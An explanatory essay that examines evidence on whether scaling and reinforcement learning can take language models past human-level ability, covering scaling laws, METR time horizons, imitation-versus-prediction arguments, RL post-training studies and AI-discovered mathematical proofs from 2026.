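The most impressive evidence for the law is a prediction that came true. The 2020 paper had advised developers to use extra computing power mainly to train larger models. Researchers at DeepMind then trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they calculated that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher should have been a quarter of the size and trained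 on four times as much text. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest model used in the calculation.

DeepMind's rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found an error in how DeepMind fitted one of its three estimates, but the corrected estimate agreed with the other two.

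So the law has held so far, though researchers have dropped the advice they drew from it in 2020. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls it a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental settings. Nothing in the mathematics of neural networks guarantees that the law will hold for models a thousand times larger.

### Lower loss and broader ability

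A low loss is of little use in itself, so the argument depends on models with lower loss also being more capable. Sutskever told Huang that the most important difference between GPT-4 and the earlier ChatGPT model was that GPT-4's base model predicted the next word more accurately. GPT-4 also did far better on school and professional exams.

The best-known report on GPT-4's abilities was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. They gave an early version of the model problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. In one test, they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. They then deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and it put the horn in the right place. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early,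 incomplete form of AGI.

That conclusion was stronger than the evidence. Bubeck and colleagues relied heavily on selected examples, and outside researchers could not test the same version of the model. OpenAI had not disclosed the training text, so readers could not rule out that it contained some of the problems. The paper also reported that the model planned poorly and made arithmetic mistakes. But "Sparks" was right that a system built mainly by text prediction had become useful in many fields at once, which few people had expected.

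The link between loss and ability is real but irregular. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists two complications. One is emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and then appear quite suddenly in larger ones. Some of the suddenness comes from the way researchers score the tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If an answer is ten tokens long and the score counts only perfect answers, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰:

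| Accuracy per token | Perfect ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in the first column looks like a leap in the second. This makes emergence less mysterious, but for someone who needs the whole answer to be right, the model still goes from useless to useful as it grows. The loss curve alone is not enough to predict which abilities will become useful, or when.

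The other complication is inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task. In one task from a 2023 collection, researchers asked models to finish a famous saying with a different word from the usual one. Larger models were more likely to write the usual ending because they had learned the saying better. That knowledge lowers the loss on ordinary text but makes this instruction harder to follow. Such cases are exceptions to a broad improvement with scale, and later training can remove some of them, but they show that predicting text and doing what a user wants are different abilities.

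### Limits of text and computing power

The scaling law implies that a hundredfold increase in computing power requires ten times as much text. In 2023, Huang mentioned an estimate that the world had between 4 trillion and 20 trillion useful tokens. Sutskever answered that there was probably more than people realised. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is more than ten trillion tokens, which is already within that range. If the estimate is even roughly right, there is not enough human writing to increase that amount tenfold.

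Developers can show a model the same text more than once, but repetition is worth less each time. The data-limited version of the scaling law replaces *D* with an effective amount of text *D*′. If *U* is the amount of unique text and *R* the number of repeats after the first reading,

*D*′ = *U* + *U* *R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

where *R*\* is a constant that sets how fast the value of repetition wears off. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15 in 2023. The first few repeats are then nearly as good as new text, but even endless repetition would be worth no more than about 16 times the unique text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* points out that the formula is too generous, because it assumes that more training never makes predictions worse, and in practice it can.

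In November 2025, Sutskever discussed these limits with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". Pretraining had attracted companies as a low-risk investment, because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model. But the data is finite, and he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

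Sutskever's view had changed less than it may seem, since he had told Patel in 2023 that the existing approach would go very far but was quite likely not the exact form that AGI would take. His main reason in 2025 was that models generalise much worse than people do, which he attributed to how they learn from experience. His view also fits the table above, in which a hundredfold increase would remove a little over half of the excess loss. That is a large improvement on a model that is already good, but the law does not imply that the result would be general intelligence.

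Companies have turned to reinforcement learning, which does not need human text to imitate. Sutskever had heard on social media that they were already using more computing power for it than for pretraining. He said it uses a lot of computing power for what the model learns. The model may take thousands of steps or more before it has a solution to score, and the simplest form of the method uses that single score to train every step.

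A pass-or-fail score in reinforcement learning carries much less information than pretraining text, which supplies the correct answer at every token. The score carries one bit if the model passes half the time, and only about 0.08 bits on average if it passes one time in a hundred. Counting bits slightly understates the value of reinforcement learning, since one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than thousands about a writer's choice of adjectives. Still, the small amount of information per attempt explains why hard tasks take so much computing power. Nearly every attempt fails at first, and the model learns little from each further failure.

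As a remedy, Sutskever suggests a value function, a part of the system that estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. He thinks a value function would save computing power but would not make anything newly possible.

A one-off gain may also have made recent progress look easier to sustain than it is. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, the developer can spend fifty times as much on it by moving money from pretraining. Once it takes up half, almost all further growth has to come from a larger budget or better methods.

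The shortage of text is a serious problem for the claim that scaling pretraining will be enough for general intelligence. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that language models are enough with further training, memory and tools, because reinforcement learning can create new practice material wherever a program can check the result.

### The AAAI survey

In a survey from AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI. The question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, but news coverage often changed it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, for instance, reported it as a question about scaling up large language models.

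The question covers all current approaches, not just language models. Anyone who doubts that scaling all of them will work should also doubt that scaling language models alone will, so at least 76% should have doubted the narrower claim. But the question leaves out new methods. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI to consist of a language model plus one or two future inventions.

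Teun van der Weij notes that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies. Academics have a smaller financial stake in the answer, but most of them had no access to the models companies were testing internally.

Later events weakened some of the reasons respondents gave. Live Science reported that they cited flattening benchmark scores and OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-5. OpenAI released the model a few months later, and it scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues.

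Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, gave Live Science a reason that does not depend on recent results. He said that current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which a signal passes through a fixed series of layers. According to Russell, these circuits can represent many concepts only approximately and at enormous size, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps.

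This is a good description of how a model produces a single token. But a reasoning model runs the circuit again for each token, with its earlier output as input, so it can carry out a procedure with far more steps than the network has layers. For example, it can multiply two long numbers by writing down one partial product at a time. This does not show that training teaches the model general procedures, nor does it answer Russell's complaint about the amount of data.

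### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of the form

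*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time that a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. A model with a horizon of ten hours does not necessarily work for ten hours, and it fails half of the tasks that take a person that long.

In the original data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

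Progress therefore sped up while Russell saw incremental gains and Sutskever declared the age of scaling over. The two trends are compatible because the scaling law describes the loss, while METR measures the tasks that models complete with tools after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that training after pretraining matters a great deal. It supports the more cautious version of the claim that language models are a basis for general intelligence, but gives little support to the idea that pretraining is enough.

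In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the online analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR (2026) had acknowledged that it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January version and estimated the rest. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

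A constant doubling time also need not mean a constant rate of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time humans take to do them. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive and the growth since 2025 look more impressive.

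The larger uncertainty is whether software tasks represent general ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but models are behind on them. The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern: the measures that showed AI progress accelerating came mostly from programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

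Everyday work may be harder for AI than either kind of test. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation of METR's measure from a separate index of benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete at that success rate, which would make those tasks about 12 minutes long.

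The comparison is a useful warning about extrapolations, but part of the gap could come from the tasks, because some workplace requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If one request in five is like that, no system can succeed more than 80% of the time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's 5 November report on research at Anthropic, which found that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

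### The falling cost of a given score

Expense is one of the main reasons to think that scaling will stall, but the trend in costs has so far supported those who expect it to continue. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

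Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to about 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies operate at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing some of the decline.

These figures measure the cost of matching scores that AI has already reached. They do not measure the cost of reaching a score for the first time, which could be rising even as old scores become almost free to match. The figures are still relevant to the cost of reinforcement learning, because most of its computing power goes into running the model to produce attempts. To the extent that models get cheaper to run at the same level of ability, developers can afford more attempts.

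### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Some critics think predicting text cannot lead to general ability, however much money is spent on it. Yann LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that a system that produces one token at a time must fail on long outputs. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

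The calculation is correct if every token carries the same independent risk and no error can be repaired. The second condition matters more. Suppose the model still goes wrong at 1% of tokens but, once off course, has a 10% chance of recovering at each further token. The share of time it spends off course then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, so at token 1,000 it has about a 91% chance of being on course.

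LeCun's assumptions were closer to the truth for base models than for models trained with reinforcement learning. A base model learns from text it didn't produce and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake can make the next more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model works from its own output, and an attempt can still score well if the model notices and fixes an error. These fixes aren't always reliable. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that a model could fix one bug but introduce a second, then fix the second but bring back the first.

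METR's results show that the rate of fatal errors, meaning errors the model never repairs, must now be far below 1% per token. If a model succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task that takes it 100,000 tokens (a figure assumed for illustration), the rate is about 7 in a million.

LeCun's point holds in a weaker form, because errors do accumulate. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each additional minute that a task would take a human. At a constant risk, the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and for 99% they are about one sixty-ninth as long. A model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. This is a serious obstacle to leaving a model alone with important work, but developers can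 reduce the rate at which errors accumulate.

### The proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They aim to show that no learning method, whether it predicts text or works by trial and error, can produce human-like cognition from data in a practical amount of time. The proof has four parts:

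1. They define a learning problem. The learner sees examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and it has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way at least slightly more often than chance.
2. They take a second problem that is already known to be hard. Given examples, decide whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
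3. They show that a fast method for the learning problem would also solve the hard one. One could run the method, test the resulting program on fresh examples and see whether it beats chance. If it does, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does.
4. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the hard problem, because it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that have resisted every attempt. If they are right, there is no fast method for the learning problem either.

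The standard for success is very low, since the program has to be only slightly better than chance. That makes the result look devastating.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objects that the proof requires a learner to cope with examples from any mathematically possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns made to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is a particular pattern, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it is one of the hard ones.

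Some ways of labelling product reviews are much harder to learn than others. If someone labelled a million reviews "good" or "bad" by applying a strong secret cipher to their letters, no known method could learn to predict the labels in a reasonable time. Predicting whether the reviewer liked the product is easy, and Radford's network learned to do this without any labels. A theorem about every possible way of labelling reviews would correctly establish that the general problem is intractable, but it would not prevent anyone from learning the labels that people care about.

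Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove that human behaviour includes the hard patterns, and nobody has such a definition. They would also have to consider the inductive biases of real learning systems, meaning the kinds of solution that a system tends to find first. A transformer finds some short programs more readily than others, and its biases may suit language and human behaviour unusually well. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that nobody has proved human behaviour to be easy to learn either. But then their theorem cannot settle the matter in advance, and the answer depends on what trained systems turn out to do.

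## What imitation means and whether an imitator can surpass its sources

Many people think that a system trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. If they are right, no amount of text or computing power will take language models past that limit. This argument depends on what "imitation" means, which can be copying what people wrote, predicting what they will write, or playing the part of someone writing it.

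### Copying, predicting and playing a part

Suppose the text so far is a child's homework with several wrong answers, and the next line begins "7 × 8 =". A system that copies finds a similar stored page and repeats what came next there, while a system that predicts gives every continuation a probability, perhaps 60% for 56 and 25% for 54, a common mistake. Software that samples from these probabilities will sometimes write 54, imitating a child who is shaky on multiplication. Getting the probabilities right is easier for a model that has learned both the correct answer and the mistakes children make, so writing 54 does not show that the model cannot multiply.

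In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer. He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97", but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to factor the result. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a paper has to forecast experimental results that the scientists only had to report.

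Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who plays you and guesses which mistakes you would make. She can guess correctly without being as error-prone as you are.

In the discussion below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader doubted that networks trained at a realistic size and on a realistic amount of text could ever predict that well. Another objected that we can infer little about what a trained network will do from what its loss function rewards. The same reader rejected Yudkowsky's remark that the models' task is harder than being human, because brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of the writers. His argument does rebut that claim. The loss keeps rewarding better prediction past the human level, but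 training may never produce a model that exceeds that level. For example, factoring huge numbers would lower the loss slightly, but no model has learned to do it.

In a 2022 post called "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a language model's prediction of text to a physics simulation, which applies the same laws to a feather and a cannonball. In Janus's view, a language model has similarly learned how text tends to develop, and running it forward can produce a physicist, a liar or a child doing homework. *Janus' Simulators* recounts that early AI safety researchers had speculated about other kinds of system, such as an agent with a built-in goal. A simulator, by contrast, can produce a character who has goals without having those goals itself.

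In a related account published in Nature in 2023, the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as role players. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, but a model may not have chosen anything. If a user regenerates the reply in which the model reveals its object, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers.

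If these accounts are right, a test of a base model partly measures the character the prompt leads it to play. A carelessly written question may get a careless answer from a model that could have given a better one. The accounts fit base models best, because later training makes a helpful assistant the default character, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct results whether or not any human writer would have produced them.

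### The argument for a human ceiling

The claim that language models cannot exceed human ability can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote.
2. A system trained to match its sources cannot do better than they do.
3. The sources contain nothing above human level.
4. Later training does not add abilities that the sources lacked.

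The first premise is true. The third is ambiguous, because "human level" could mean the level of one person or of everyone together. Nobody is an expert in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky at once, so a model that only matched the best writer in each field would surpass every individual in breadth. The training text also includes measurements, computer output and other things that no one worked out unaided.

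The second premise is provably true in a narrow setting. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that perfectly learns the combined behaviour of several experts who all face the same questions equally often. If the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, the model's average score is the average of the experts' scores. For example, if three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%, which is less than the best expert. This no longer holds if the software always picks the model's most probable answer.

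### Why a majority can beat its members

Suppose eleven people answer a question with two possible answers, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time, because six or more of them are rarely wrong at once. If they all make the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than any one of them. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right less often than any one of them.

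| Number of people | Each right 70%, independent errors | Each right 70%, same errors | Each right 40%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% | 25% |
| 21 | 97% | 70% | 17% |

A model trained on many people's answers assigns each answer a probability close to the share of people who gave it. A setting called temperature controls how closely the output follows the majority. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a split of 70 to 30 becomes 84 to 16, and close to 0 the software nearly always picks the most popular answer.

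Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated below a cutoff of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

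At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. A player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93% against the weaker player, so the first model was far better than anyone whose games it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed its sources. Most of the benefit of the lower temperature came from a few positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and because they blunder in different ways, the most popular move is usually not a blunder.

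The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are less diverse, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel, and they found less variety in that model's data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets that also differ in other ways. They add that the experiment is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. A majority vote can recover a good move that weak players often find, but not one that almost none of them would consider.

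*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes two more ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world, so they could control exactly what each expert knew. They first repeated the voting result. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common.

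The second way is selection. If lawyers write more about law than other people do, most of what a model reads about law comes from people who know it. This helps even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as they rarely write about the subject.

The third way an imitator can surpass its sources is generalisation. One expert might know which institution a scientist works at, and another might know which city that institution is in. A model that learns to connect such facts can name the city where the scientist works, although neither expert could. Generalisation is the most important of the three for general intelligence, since it can produce an answer that appears nowhere in the sources. It also depends most on what the network has learned, because a model that memorised each fact separately could not connect them.

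So the second premise is false as a general rule. It still holds for errors that most writers share, and some of the models' mistakes resemble common human ones.

### Learning from results instead of resemblance

The fourth premise is that later training on checkable tasks no longer rewards a model for resembling people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned from scratch by playing against itself and beat human experts, so learning from results is not inherently limited to human performance.

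Language models cannot start from scratch as chess programs can, because random moves still finish games and sometimes win them, but random tokens will practically never form a proof. Developers therefore begin with a pretrained model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, two right answers out of eight give an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

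If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens on the problems that would extend the model's abilities. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would need, on average, about 1,250 groups of eight to get its first success. Reinforcement learning might therefore remove the human standard without taking the model beyond what it could already do.

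### What repeated sampling revealed

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This invented example with two problems shows how a model can get better by one measure and worse by another:

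| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with one try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models from the Qwen and Llama families with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one try, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries.

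A model can also reach the right answer by luck if it has enough tries. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 they checked. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

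The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and had made it lose some rare ones. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve. In these experiments, imitation therefore added more new ability than reinforcement learning did.

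Later studies of other small models mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each within 64 tries. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring it close to the version trained with reinforcement learning. One would expect this on the role-playing account, because the opening words indicate what kind of text is coming, and some kinds contain more careful reasoning than others.

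The largest of these comparisons, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), covers 20 published models. Yang divides each improvement into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. But all 20 models started from reasoning models, most of which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so there may have been less left for reinforcement learning to add.

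Making existing abilities more reliable matters a great deal on long tasks, where errors accumulate. A model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about nine times in ten.

The phrase "already in the base model" also needs a limit on the number of tries, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in a trivial sense every proof is already there. Yue and colleagues accept this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of tries, up to about a thousand.

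### Evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained for much longer solved problems on which the base model failed no matter how many tries it had. Yang tested a later version of the ProRL model and found that, by Yang's main measure, its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing in time. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks, but they suggest that the new abilities may not carry over to other subjects.

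Experiments with invented tasks give clearer answers, because researchers can control what a model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model separate operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. For example, one operation might reverse a word and another double each letter, so that "cat" becomes "tac" and then "ttaacc". The model learned to combine operations, and could solve longer combinations than it had practised. They also found that the skill carried over to another task if the model already had that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. They think earlier studies missed such learning because those studies used tasks that base models could already solve given enough tries, which left little room for improvement.

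In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on a letter-replacement puzzle in which they could inspect every step. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single replacements. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final letter, it began to go straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused such shortcuts on new problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

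They also trained a second copy to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then stalled, because it copied everything in those attempts, even the invalid steps that happened not to spoil the answer. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it can discourage steps that are more common in failures. This is direct evidence that learning from results can improve a model further than imitation can, even when both start from the same model and use the same kind of score.

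However, the hardest problems were hard because a solution made of single replacements would not fit in the 256 tokens allowed. With more tokens, the original model might have solved some of them slowly. The shortcuts were new procedures, but the experiment doesn't show that the trained model could solve problems the original couldn't have solved at any length. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to simplify logic circuits. In 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut it had never needed in training.

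In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies emerge from reinforcement learning. They first taught models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning, the models that had learned both methods chose the right one for each problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. Those that had learned only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none discovered the other.

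Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the results differ largely because the models began with different abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to produce a complete solution that it already finds sometimes. It can also combine known steps into a new solution, but only if an attempt occasionally succeeds. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every step but still learned nothing because they never completed a solution in training. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get learning started. Cai and colleagues similarly found that, on real mathematics problems, a few solutions from a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points over the base model.

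More informative rewards could also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that models can learn behaviours they almost never showed at the start if the reward is correct and frequent enough to guide them through intermediate stages.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong, though reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and most used far less reinforcement learning. They show what reinforcement learning can do, but not how much it contributed to a model like Astra.

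### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematical results from 2026 are a harder test for the idea of a human ceiling, because there was no human solution to copy. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A three-by-three grid with unit spacing, for example, has 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only barely faster than *n*, and the model disproved the conjecture.

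According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the model solved the problem in one shot. The magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck, who led the "Sparks" paper and now works at OpenAI, whether Lean or another outside method had helped. He replied that the model reasons as a person would and that people don't use Lean when they reason. He also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought, but the release was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't tell from the summary how the model searched for it.

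A language model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The conjecture says that if a system of polynomial equations passes a certain test at every point, another system of polynomials can undo it. The counterexample fits in a single social media post. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought the counterexample was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

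The models had more support in producing the two November results. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem limits how much less of its input a quantum computer needs to read than a classical computer when answering yes-or-no questions about random data. The system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had worked through and understood it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months, and the work drew on Lean and its large library of formal mathematics.

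None of these systems could have copied its proof from an existing one. A majority vote would not have produced the proofs either, and for the unit distance problem it would probably have favoured Erdős's mistaken conjecture. The systems may have combined known ideas in new ways, as human mathematicians do. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, describes reasoning models as doing "approximate retrieval", closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Even if he is right, these systems produced results that no person had found.

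The language model deserves credit even when software checks its proofs. A checker makes it safe to try many ideas, but it only accepts or rejects what it receives. If a proof takes 100 steps with ten plausible options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the model has to propose good ones. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* also points out that DeepMind's 2024 system worked inside Lean and reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems for it. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal level.

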